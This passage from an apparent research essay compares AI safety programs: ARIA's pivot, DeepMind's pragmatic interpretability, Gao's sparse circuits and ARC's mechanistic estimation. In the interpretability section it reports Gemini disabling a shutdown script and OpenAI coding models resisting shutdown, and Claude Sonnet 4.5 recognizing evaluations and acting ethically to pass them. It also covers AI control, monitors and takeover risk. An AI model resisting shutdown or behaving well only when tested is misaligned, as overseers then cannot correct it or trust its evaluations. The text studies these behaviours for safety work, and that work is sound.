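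The same call asked applicants how their results would compare with off-the-shelf tools, and how much of the expected improvement would come from general progress in AI. ARIA had therefore recognized this risk months before it acted, but had not said how much outside progress would make it cancel the competition. Stating such a kill criterion might have saved work for the applicants, who had to write up to 50 pages and find £3.6 million in conditional funding from other sources. Anyone could apply, including teams ARIA hadn't paid to prepare. Nobody in ARIA's account objected to the decision, but it doesn't include the applicants.

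### What ARIA kept and what it gave up

In May 2026, ARIA published a new thesis by Nora Ammann, who had become the program's director. The program still ends in 2027 and still develops mathematical ways to describe a system and prove that it is safe. It moved the £18 million into this work to build free tools that large numbers of AI agents can use to write and check proofs.

Better AI made the canceled award less valuable, but it makes these tools more valuable because more capable agents can prove more with them. Dalrymple expects the tools to help AI development too. AI companies could train models with them, and a proof checker is harder to fool than a set of test cases because a proof has to cover every case.

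The program now starts with cybersecurity. Engineers have shown that software with proven properties can resist determined attackers, even when it runs on a crewed helicopter, but the proofs took so much labor that few people wrote them. ARIA is funding teams to build such software with AI in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each result. Attacks every few weeks expose failures much sooner than a two-year effort to build a general system would.

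The larger change was to the program's purpose. When ARIA explained the cancellation in November 2025, it said it believed in the original vision as strongly as before. Six months later, it thought countries were less likely to agree on gatekeepers in time, and it turned to making society more resilient instead. Secure software would limit the damage a misaligned AI or a criminal could do, but it would not make the AI behave as its developers intend. ARIA's technical ambitions have grown, but the program now offers a smaller contribution to alignment itself, which it is more likely to deliver.

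MIRI and ARIA thus moved in opposite directions on international agreement. MIRI prioritized an agreement because its technical plans looked even less likely to work, while ARIA stopped relying on an agreement because its technical plan could be useful without one. They had different agreements in mind, but each group was comparing an agreement with its own next best option, so both decisions could be reasonable even if the groups had the same view of world politics.

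### Comparing what ended the programs

MIRI ended two programs for somewhat different reasons, so the table has four rows.

| Program | Main trigger | What another group with the same idea should do |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's 2017 program | Slow progress inside the project | Lower its estimate, and find out which of Soares's three causes applied |
| MIRI's agent foundations team | Leaders' loss of hope, mostly about timing | Decide by its own timeline |
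| Superalignment | Lost support | Change its estimate little, and secure resources first |
| ARIA's machine-learning award | Outside progress | Work on something that better AI makes more useful |

The second row leaves the most room for disagreement. The median forecast in MIRI's 2023 poll was that AGI was nine years away. Someone who used the equal mix of forecasts from the previous section would put 49% of the probability after 2034, and could reasonably fund some agent foundations research that MIRI's leaders thought too slow. They would also have to disagree with the leaders' doubts about the approach itself.

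Kill criteria usually cover only a program's own results, so they would have caught at most the first of these four endings. In its yearly review, the team of five could also compare the staff and computing power it received with what it was promised, and test how far the best general-purpose model gets on its research problem without the team's theory. If the model makes more progress in a year than the team does, the team should ask which parts of its work will still be needed.

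Leaders also have reasons to prefer some explanations to others. Citing outside progress is the most comfortable, because it implies that nobody failed, and citing lost support puts the blame on somebody else. ARIA's explanation deserves more trust than most because anyone could compare it with measurements METR had published. Soares's deserves some trust because he admitted a failure that few outsiders could have detected, although the next team can't learn from his account whether to try the idea again.

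## The dispute over ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave up its moonshot for an incremental program in the same field. In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, Nanda said his view of the field had moved from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal." Other researchers, including some at OpenAI, still pursue the goal his team dropped, and the two sides have argued publicly over the choice.

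### What the ambitious goal was

When a neural network processes a prompt, it combines the prompt with billions of numbers called weights to produce more numbers, called activations, and then an answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what these numbers mean. Researchers can read and change any of them, but they don't understand most of them.

For example, a researcher can look for where a model stores a fact by asking it which sport Michael Jordan plays and then which sport Babe Ruth plays. The researcher reruns the second question with one piece of the network's activations copied from the first run. If the answer changes from baseball to basketball, that piece probably carries the fact.

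The ambitious goal is to reverse-engineer a network almost completely, as a programmer might recover readable code from a compiled program. Researchers look for *circuits*, small sets of connected parts that do one job. If they could account for everything a network does, they could find any plan it had to deceive people.

The main obstacle is that a single neuron rarely represents just one concept and may respond to several unrelated ones. Networks seem to store more concepts than they have neurons by representing each concept as a distinct pattern across many neurons. Researchers call this *superposition*.

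### What DeepMind learned from sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, smaller network trained to separate these patterns. It learns a long list of patterns and must rebuild each activation by adding up multiples of only a few of them. Suppose an activation is (4, 4, 2.1). The list includes (1, 0, 1), which appears in text about dogs, and (1, 2, 0), which appears in French text. Twice the first plus twice the second is (4, 4, 2), so a researcher can read the activation as a French passage about dogs. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and the lists can contain millions of patterns.

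The leftover 0.1 is the reconstruction error. For much of 2024, Nanda's team measured its progress by how small this error was for a given number of patterns. The team improved on this measure but could not tell what the improvement was worth, as it explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). An error of zero would have been wonderful but was very unlikely, and the error that remained could be noise or something important. When researchers made SAEs larger, they found new concepts in what had previously been error.

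The team learned more by applying SAEs to specific tasks. It had predicted that a detector built from a few SAE patterns would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary *probe*, a simple classifier trained directly on activations, but this was mostly false. SAEs also did poorly at removing knowledge from models, but they were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a signal for whether the model has information about a person the user has mentioned. The team cut back its SAE research because the method didn't seem useful enough to justify the resources the field was devoting to it.

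The team had other reasons for the change besides SAEs. Models had begun to show behavior that safety researchers had only predicted, such as recognizing when they were being tested, so there was more to study directly. Most interpretability methods worked poorly on that behavior, which involved large models reasoning at length and using tools. The team was also disappointed by how little had come from ambitious work, including its own.

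### How proxy tasks work

The team now starts from what it calls a North Star, a goal that would clearly help make advanced AI safe, and then picks a proxy task that researchers can attempt on today's models. They check a proxy task by asking whether success would make them believe they were closer to the goal, and reducing reconstruction error failed this test.

A proxy task can test understanding of a model. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other teams tried to discover it. But the material the teams received included the documents used to plant the goal, so a clever search could find the answer with little understanding of the model. The DeepMind team warns that any proxy can go wrong in this way. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would score well on a test full of such confessions but miss a careful liar.

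The team also tries the simplest methods first. Google's Gemini model sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, so researchers read the model's written reasoning. The resistance seemed to come from an instruction to finish a set of math problems, which the model could not follow if it was shut down. When the researchers told the model that allowing the shutdown mattered more, the resistance stopped. They ended the project there, without analyzing activations. Other researchers later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation may not cover every model.

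The DeepMind post sets a time limit for exploratory work, ideally about two weeks. Researchers must then find a proxy task that confirms what they think they have learned, or try something else. A team may extend the limit once, and the post allows more time for kinds of research that need it.

### The test that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized

In the team's main example, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rate of misaligned behavior fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them.

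Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a *steering vector* to reduce this awareness. They compared the model's activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern associated with being tested, then subtracted that pattern while the model ran. The measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. In a talk on his team's change of direction, Nanda stressed that simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. SAEs did no better than simple steering, although they were developed partly to find cleaner patterns of this kind.

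The example is good evidence that partial understanding can repair a broken safety test, but weaker evidence about the true rate of misalignment. The subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the real rate could be higher. It could also be lower, if the pattern for "this is a test" overlaps with one for good behavior and subtracting it made the model behave worse. The DeepMind team doubts that this happened but considers it important to check.

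According to the DeepMind post, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research, when his team follows its curiosity. The most persuasive example of pragmatic interpretability therefore came from a team that relies on such tasks less than DeepMind recommends.

### Gao's defense of the ambitious goal

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving his own opinion, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He first argues that behavior alone is often not enough to distinguish between explanations, especially if a model is scheming. He compares studying behavior to debugging by printing out a few values at a time, which can leave a programmer with a false picture that a proper debugger would correct at once.

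Gao also argues that understanding should carry over to future models, which will probably be very different from today's. Someone who knows why a safety method works has a better idea of which changes would break it. He thinks many pragmatic methods will certainly stop working at some point, and that their users are hoping they last long enough.

Gao thinks DeepMind's complaint about weak feedback doesn't apply to all ambitious work, because researchers can test an explanation by replacing part of the network with it. If they think they know when a certain pattern appears, they can substitute the values their explanation predicts and see whether the model still performs as well. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use easier versions and plan to tighten them. Replacement tests are a better measure than reconstruction error alone because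 they check whether the explanation is true of the model. But funders can't tell from a series of easier tests how far away the strictest one is, and fusion's triple product had the same problem.

Gao's best evidence is how much simpler circuits have become. A well-known 2022 study explained one simple language behavior with more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500 channels. It also left out another major part of the network. Gao's group can now explain behavior of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

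### How sparse circuits work

The newer circuits come from networks that researchers train to be readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron could then connect to only a few others, which made the network less likely to spread a concept across many neurons.

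They tested the models on 20 simple tasks in the programming language Python and removed everything a model didn't need for each task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, or *dense*, networks that predicted text equally well. One circuit, which has nine connections, closes quoted text with a single or double quotation mark to match the opening one. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head finds the place where the first neuron was active and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, so the model produces the matching mark.

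Researchers used their explanation of another circuit to make a prediction that could have failed. The model decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two opening brackets among 8 pieces of text average 0.25, but among 80 pieces they average 0.025, which is less than the 0.125 for one bracket among 8. The researchers therefore expected the model to mistake a long nested list for a simple one, and it did. Long lists also misled dense models of similar ability. In Lakatos's terms, this result is progressive because the explanation predicted a failure that nobody had been looking for.

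The main caveat, which Gao acknowledges, is that these circuits come from specially trained models, so comparing them with the 2022 circuit isn't entirely fair. The bracket result also partly addresses this caveat by showing that a lesson from a sparse model can hold for an ordinary one, but both models were small and the task was easy. The researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, choosing tasks that looked simple, and each circuit took about a day.

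A more serious problem is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of the same ability. Gao and his coauthors say that nobody will be able to build a leading model this way. If the computing power available to a developer doubled every year, the developer could build a sparse version of today's best model in about seven to ten years, but the best dense models would be far ahead by then. Gao hopes instead to build a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and use what he learns to work up to larger models. He and his coauthors have also begun linking sparse models to existing dense ones, with preliminary success on two simple tasks.

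### Whether full understanding is possible

One commenter on Gao's post argued that full human understanding of a capable AI is probably unattainable, because the AI contains more detail about the world than any person can keep in mind. Asking only that someone be able to answer any particular question after enough study doesn't help much. To be certain of the answer, that person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network overrides it, which again requires knowing the whole network.

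A defender of ambitious interpretability could settle for answers that are probably right. The commenter replied that even these are hard to get, because when researchers disable one part of a network to see what it does, other parts may compensate, making the disabled part look less important than it was. The commenter also asked why anyone would still call such a modest aim "ambitious."

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a related philosophical argument for treating explanations as tools for prediction and control instead of looking for the one true algorithm inside a network. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible, and his paper with Rajaram allows that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description." Nobody has proved that full understanding is impossible, so this isn't a refutation like Gödel's. But because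 it may be impossible, the ambitious program needs partial results that are valuable even without a complete explanation.

### The exchange over "marginalist" research

Alignment researcher Richard Ngo objected to DeepMind's reasoning more than to its choice of projects. In a comment on the team's post, he argued that asking how a project will have an impact, and whether it will pay off within ten years, steers people away from important discoveries. He thought it was nearly impossible to identify in advance how the greatest breakthroughs would have an impact. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world before developing them.

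Ngo then complained more broadly that many AI safety researchers had a "marginalist" mindset and were no longer even trying to do work that could solve alignment. He later said he mainly meant other parts of the field. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, replied that many people believe marginal work can greatly reduce the risk. In his view, the vast majority of progress comes from marginal improvements, so anyone who thinks such improvements could be enough should generally favor them.

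Both claims may be true without showing which kind of work the next researcher should choose. Suppose 900 projects have no plan for impact and produce nine breakthroughs, while 100 projects have a plan and produce one. Then 90% of breakthroughs come from projects without a plan, as Ngo would expect, but a project with a plan is just as likely to produce one. Shah's claim has the same limitation. If 95 researchers each produce one unit of incremental progress and five others produce an average of five units each from breakthroughs, about 79% of all progress is incremental, even though the five contribute five times as much per person.

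A few past examples support Ngo's view. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists findings that led to better AI systems. For example, the discovery of *induction heads*, parts of a network that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text, helped researchers design new kinds of language model. But these by-products mostly made AI more capable, which could even be harmful for alignment if it brings the deadline closer.

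Ngo came to regret the word "marginalist" because it conflated two things he disliked: work aimed mainly at persuading politicians and company leaders, and engineering that tries to make models safer without a deep understanding of why it works. He wanted more science that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and he feared that pragmatic interpretability would begin as engineering and drift toward persuasion. The Sonnet 4.5 work could serve either purpose, since a better test can help developers fix a model or just give them a more alarming figure to show people.

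### Whether simple baselines are a fair test

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, makes a different argument against the pragmatic approach. Studying a model's internals takes extra work, but pragmatic researchers judge the results against simple methods, such as changing the prompt, that don't need that work. The projects that survive are then those that beat a simple method, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. The post recommends choosing between understanding the model and improving the metric, because a team that tries to do both will end up only improving the metric.

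The danger is real, because a funder who supported only the winner of each year's comparison would have dropped neural networks well before 2012. But a developer who needs to catch a deceptive model now should use whatever method catches it, and it is useful to know when a complicated tool does worse than a well-written prompt. The comparison helps developers choose a safety method, but it is a poor way to judge whether a line of research has a future. DeepMind's rules partly allow for this distinction because they count a correct and surprising prediction as success, which would include the bracket prediction.

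Success on a task can also mislead. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the proxy but fail at the real goal. Nanda gave Wiblin the example of researchers who edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model even gave train directions to Rome, so they seemed to have rewritten its memory. Later work suggested they had added a new, much stronger memory on top of the old one. If someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model answered Rome.

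### Results since December 2025

Gao had conceded that neurons and connections picked at random from his sparse models were much harder to understand than those in the circuits he had isolated. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) improves on this, reporting that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time. This was not true of the dense models it examined. The ambitious program has therefore made progress in models built to be interpretable, where it was already strongest, but the gap between them and ordinary models remains.

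Explanations of older circuits have held up less well. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) rechecked an attention head that earlier researchers had labeled a "previous-token head," meaning that it attends to the piece of text just before the current one. In 150 ordinary examples, the head attended most strongly to that piece only 42% of the time. This supports Gao's demand for stricter tests, but also suggests that some of the field's accepted explanations were only partly right.

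Anthropic introduced the most discussed new method, the *natural language autoencoder*, in May 2026. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes how it replaces an SAE's list of patterns with ordinary English. One modified copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original.

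Reconstruction error has misled people here too. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions in one early experiment identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple probes were better at classifying the same activations. A library's shelf mark similarly identifies a book almost perfectly without revealing its contents. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that, in general, reconstruction checks only whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation, so the description can still include false claims.

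In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested the method on auditing tasks, as DeepMind would have advised. One task was to notice when a model had made something up without saying so. Every score improved early in training, but longer training made some worse. A team that watched only the reconstruction score could have kept training past the point where the tool was most useful. Dan Mossing is also one of Gao's coauthors on sparse circuits, so using proxy tasks evidently doesn't require giving up the ambitious goal.

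These results support DeepMind's view of how to measure progress more than its view of what to work on. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe models designed to be interpretable as a mixture of the two approaches, because engineers build these models differently in order to understand them fully. They consider it unclear whether such models can ever be understood completely.

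### Odds, time and goals

The two sides differ less about the odds of success than their titles suggest. Nanda told Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead, and in its post his team says only that it can't rule out success with more time and investment. Gao calls the work a big bet that might be impossible. Neither side gives a probability, so their estimates could be 2% and 10%, or 10% and 30%.

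They differ more about time. DeepMind wants its work to pay off within about ten years and especially values results within two to five. Another commenter on Gao's post thought "promising" should mean that a line of work could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. The equal mix of forecasts used earlier puts slightly less than half the probability more than ten years after the DeepMind post, so neither horizon is unreasonable. But longer timelines alone wouldn't bring the DeepMind team back to its old program, because it thinks research with quick feedback makes faster progress and would prefer it even if AGI were twenty years away.

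The deepest disagreement is about goals. Ngo wants methods that let people know in advance that they have worked, while Shah is content with methods that make catastrophe less likely, even if nobody can be sure beforehand. Suppose one new model in five would be dangerously misaligned. An engineering fix might reduce that to one in ten without showing which models were still misaligned. A perfect check would not reduce the share, but a developer could use it to hold back the misaligned models and release the rest safely. The check is therefore better if developers would act on it, but worthless if they would release the misaligned models anyway.

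*What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?*, a comment on the DeepMind post, makes a similar demand. It argues that ambitious work might one day guarantee that an AI is reporting its beliefs honestly, while pragmatic work seems only to strengthen existing plans. Nanda doesn't think people should expect such guarantees from any field of safety, and would rather combine several imperfect safeguards. Extra safeguards help much less if they all miss the same deceptive models, so someone who expects this has more reason to want Gao's program to continue.

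A person can expect the ambitious work to matter without being very pessimistic. Ngo was more hopeful than Yudkowsky when they debated how difficult alignment would be (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021), and in the exchange with Shah he still put the chance of catastrophe below 50%. Shah found it odd to combine that expectation with this estimate, because if the outcome is in doubt, many ordinary improvements should help. Ngo answered that engineering can also do harm, so people who rely on it are relying on luck.

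The two sides nearly agree on the overall mix of research. In its post, DeepMind's team calls ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several and doesn't ask anyone to stop working on it. The commenter who thought full understanding unattainable wanted most of the ambitious projects to continue, partly because they seemed more likely to apply to future systems. The two sides still disagree about which approach the next researcher should take, and the answer depends on how many people already work on each. DeepMind's team believes that most of the field still favors curiosity-driven science, but finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded. Because of diminishing returns, the team's advice also becomes less valid as more people follow it. If nearly everyone did, the field could lose its only serious attempt at a complete explanation.

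## ARC's theoretical bet and the option of waiting for AI researchers

ARC also wants complete explanations of neural networks, but it doesn't expect anyone to be able to read them. Each explanation would be a mathematical object, perhaps as large as the network, that a computer would use to predict what the network will do. Paul Christiano founded ARC in 2021, later led AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and returned to run ARC in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC* he quantified his bet, which neither side of the interpretability dispute has done.

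### Why current methods might fail together

Christiano sorts most alignment research into three groups: adjusting training so that a model will behave well in new situations, building monitors and controls to stop a model that behaves badly, and looking for signs of misalignment. He gives a 20–30% chance that these methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, meaning that developers could no longer use them to get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over.

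He expects the methods within each group to fail together. Adjusting training may not help, because very capable models may all learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers set it up. Monitoring works only while people can recognize a malicious action when somebody points it out. Detecting misalignment doesn't fix it, so a developer who finds it would still need methods from the first two groups.

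More methods of the same kind would add little protection, as with the ten theory teams that shared an assumption. If a shared cause has a 25% chance of making every current method fail, adding ten similar methods can't lower the chance of total failure below 25%. Adding one method with just a 10% chance of surviving that cause would lower that minimum to 22.5%.

A commenter thought Christiano was too optimistic about current methods. The commenter argued that most "alignment techniques" just reward models for behavior vaguely associated with being good, and that there is little reason to think this will work on superintelligence. Christiano replied that he counts this kind of adjustment as an existing technique and thinks it is more likely to work than the commenter does. If the commenter is right, current methods have a more than 20–30% chance of breaking down, and a backup plan is more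 valuable.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (posting as evhub, 2025) says he considers most current language models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future systems.

### Predicting a network without running it

The usual way to measure how often a model misbehaves is to run it on many inputs and count the cases. According to AIcrowd, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, this may fail because the behavior may be too rare to turn up and a capable model is unlikely to fall for an obvious trap.

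The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* shows how knowledge of a network's structure could help estimate the chance of a rare catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a chance of one in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is one in 10¹⁸, so finding one by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the chance of each separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

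ARC wants its estimates to be *mechanistic*. It has not formally defined the word, but the main rule is never to assume that unchecked behavior resembles checked behavior. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the researcher Mike Winer's own view of the agenda, illustrates the rule with prime numbers. Each whole number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the problem is to find the average score of the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion.

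Suppose we check 100 of the 2³⁰ numbers and find that 60 score +1 and 40 score −1. A sampler would estimate an average of 0.2. A mechanistic estimator starts at zero, because we have no reason to expect more of one sign or to think that one number's score is evidence about another's. It then adds only what the 100 numbers contribute to the average, which is 20 divided by 2³⁰, or about 0.00000002. The mechanistic estimate is much better, since the true average is very close to zero. For a network that might be deceptive, the same rule prevents people from trusting it on every input because it behaved well on the ones they checked.

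ARC's central conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is that mechanistic estimates never have to be worse than sampling. For every type of network there should be an estimator, and for every network of that type a short explanation, such that the estimator's average squared error is at most

variance of the network's output ÷ N

N is the number of random inputs the network could have processed in the time the estimator takes. If a network answers yes half the time, the variance is 0.25, and with N = 10,000 the typical error must be at most half a percentage point.

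This first version has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC therefore requires one explanation to work for a large family of questions, and chooses the question at random after the explanation is written. ARC also hopes to beat sampling, because an estimator that matches it on every possible network should do far better on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

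A developer could use such an estimator during training to calculate a model's chance of causing a catastrophe, then adjust the model to lower that chance, without waiting for a catastrophe to appear in a test.

### The two bets

Christiano's plan depends first on the claim that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. He thinks this is very likely. Mathematicians and physicists are often surprised by the result of a calculation, but in nearly every case they have eventually understood it.

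The prime-number example is encouraging. Winer noted in June that ARC would expect a reason if the scores didn't behave as though they were independent, and that their independence would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. A proof of that hypothesis, found with AI, appeared in November 2026, and it implies that the pluses and minuses cancel about as well as coin flips would. The proof took 167 years, but mathematicians had relied on the rough argument for the cancellation long before that. ARC needs good rough arguments of this kind, not proofs, so the long wait counts less against its plan than it might seem to.

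The second bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behavior it explains. Developers find a network's behavior by gradient descent, and ARC hopes to find the explanation by a similar search, at a cost comparable to that of training. If the two costs were equal, a model would cost its developer twice as much. Christiano gives this bet a less than 50% chance of being right.

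AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, shows how an explanation can exist but be impractical to use. In principle, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a list of random numbers describe AlphaZero's network completely. But using this short description would require repeating the training. Winer suggests that a useful explanation might be a series of descriptions, each longer than the last but faster to run.

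Studying only the finished network may not work either. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code except what it does on each input. If a network's weights could hide a plan in this way, inspecting them would not reveal it. ARC therefore intends to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

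### How much of the plan works

ARC's best result so far concerns networks with random weights. A typical artificial neuron passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise outputs zero. If the input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, calculus gives the average output, about 0.40, without any need to test inputs. This is harder in later layers, where the neurons' inputs are correlated and no longer follow a bell curve exactly. ARC's algorithm tracks means, variances and more complicated correlations from one layer to the next.

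In his post *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice president of research, reports that mechanistic estimation is more accurate than sampling for wide random networks, both in theory and in practice. He compares this result to part of the first step in a proof by induction. The next step, which he expects to be much harder, is to keep the estimate accurate as training changes the network. The paper behind his post, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), leaves open whether the method can work for very deep or very narrow networks.

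This result is good evidence that ARC can build estimators but hardly any evidence for the second bet, because a random network has learned nothing. The table shows the status of each part of the plan in June 2026, according to Winer.

| Part of the plan | State |
|---|---|
| Estimate a network's average behavior mechanistically | Works for wide random networks |
| Find structure during training and use it | No nontrivial example fully understood |
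| Handle real-world inputs, such as users' requests | Technical questions identified, very little work done |
| Say which behavior to reward | Very little recent work |
| Notice good results produced for the wrong reasons | Optional, and nobody has stated it as a precise conjecture |

The second row is the most urgent. Winer says that fully understanding a toy example would be a huge win, and that continued failure to do so would be a huge red flag. In August, Christiano said ARC could not yet explain even the simplest trained networks. He said it would be a huge milestone to explain the ones in AlgZoo, ARC's own collection of tiny networks. One commenter replied that a private tool already explains the AlgZoo networks and offered to show it to ARC. Christiano also said ARC would give up on a method that doesn't scale as well as training does.

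ARC has also invited outsiders to improve its algorithms. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates of what random networks do. The last round used networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons each, and submissions closed on October 17, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

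An entry in an earlier round shows how a contest can reward the wrong thing. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) explains how the entry scored 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling by running every network on the same carefully spaced inputs and speeding up the arithmetic. The method is a clever test, but it doesn't explain anything about the particular network. As with DeepMind's proxy tasks, ARC has to ask whether a better score means it is closer to its goal.

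### Testing Christiano's numbers

Christiano's 10% estimate is for full success before broadly superhuman AI makes ARC's researchers obsolete. A funder using the earlier formula would therefore count the deadline twice by multiplying this estimate by the chance of finishing in time.

The two bets are only part of the difficulty. If "very likely" means 90% and "less than even" means 40%, there is a 36% chance that both bets are right. An overall 10% chance of success then implies that, even if both are right, ARC has only about a 28% chance of finishing the job in time.

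He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If the whole benefit came from full successes that would not otherwise occur, then at a 10% chance of success, each would reduce the risk by 0.4 ÷ 0.1 = 4 percentage points, or a fifth of the total. That seems modest given that he also says success would cut the risk by a lot, but someone else might reach the same result without ARC. If that were true of half of ARC's successes, each of the others would reduce the risk by 8 points. He also counts some benefits that fall short of full success, which lowers the figure.

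To see whether 4 to 8 points is plausible, suppose existing methods have a 25% chance of breaking down, and half of those cases end in a takeover. Those takeovers would account for 12.5 of the 20 points of risk. A success that cut the risk by 4 points would prevent about a third of them, and one that cut it by 8 points would prevent about two thirds. His numbers are therefore consistent with each other, provided that developers would use the method.

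These estimates may be too optimistic, since Christiano runs ARC and his post was partly an advertisement for staff. If the chance of success is 3% instead of 10%, the reduction in risk shrinks to about 0.12 percentage points. He also claims that the risk would fall greatly if every similar project were as promising, but if each one independently cut the remaining risk by 2%, it would take about 34 of them to halve it.

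Christiano thinks ARC could discover a failure within 6 to 12 months, a window that ends between February and August 2027. How informative that test is depends on what he means by a "significant" probability of finding out. If ARC would detect 30% of the ways it could be doomed, finding no failure in that year should raise its chance of success from 10% to about 14%, compared with 31% in the earlier example, where a first-year test caught three quarters of doomed projects. ARC could make its test more convincing by saying now which result on AlgZoo would make it stop. It has been open about criticism before, as when Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, recommended three posts on the agenda's problems by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher.

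The time available may also have changed. In November, Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*, interview). If he expects less time than he did in August, his 10% estimate should fall too, unless AI speeds up ARC's work enough to compensate. If the chance were one in three every year, an eight-year program would be a very poor bet, so ARC's case depends on finishing much sooner.

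### What readers objected to

One reader asked what ARC's explanation of a chess program would look like if nobody could read it. Christiano answered that it would never reveal that "the model is not trying to win," because the word "trying" would not appear in it. But the estimate of the model's chance of winning a particular game would drop if it wasn't trying. Similarly, the estimated chance that an investigation would find something horribly wrong should jump when a model starts trying to take over.

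This works only if an investigation would reveal the takeover. Christiano suggested asking about a more thorough investigation, in which people would first shut down all the AI. He thought that would get ARC most of what it wants, but admitted it was still far from bulletproof.

Another reader argued that the facts ARC needs lie outside the network. Whether an employee did what a manager wanted depends on what the manager meant, what both of them knew and who else was affected. Similarly, a complete account of the computation behind a model's action doesn't reveal whether the action was helpful or manipulative. Christiano didn't answer this comment directly, but he told someone with a similar question that ARC is now working only on quantities with precise definitions. He has ideas for referring to things that nobody can define well, but called these ideas far from a complete story. The reader's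 objection is the most serious one, because ARC could win both bets and still not know which quantity to estimate.

The same questioner asked why a model that had learned to fool behavioral tests wouldn't learn to fool the explanations too. Christiano replied that behavioral tests in training can't distinguish a good model from one that will behave differently later, but a mechanistic estimate can depend on what the model would do in situations that never came up. ARC would still have to show that its estimates stay accurate when a model is trying to defeat them.

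Another commenter warned that someone who can find compact explanations of how AIs think could probably use them to build more efficient AIs. Christiano did not reply to this point. Like the by-products of interpretability, such explanations could bring the deadline closer.

### The case for waiting

ARC's work is mostly mathematics, and in 2026 AI became extremely good at mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson describes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture by OpenAI's AI. The conjecture concerns how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best answers to many hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on it for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. OpenAI also proved that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory. This result is related to ARC's question of whether careful deduction can replace random sampling.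 The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

If AI can do this, it may seem wasteful for people to spend years on a theory that AI could soon finish much faster. Suppose a theory needs eight years of human work, and AI will make all of that work five times as fast starting two years from now. A team that starts today does two years of work before then and the remaining six in 1.2 years, so it finishes after 3.2 years. A team that waits for the AI finishes after 3.6 years, so the first team's two years of human effort save only about five months.

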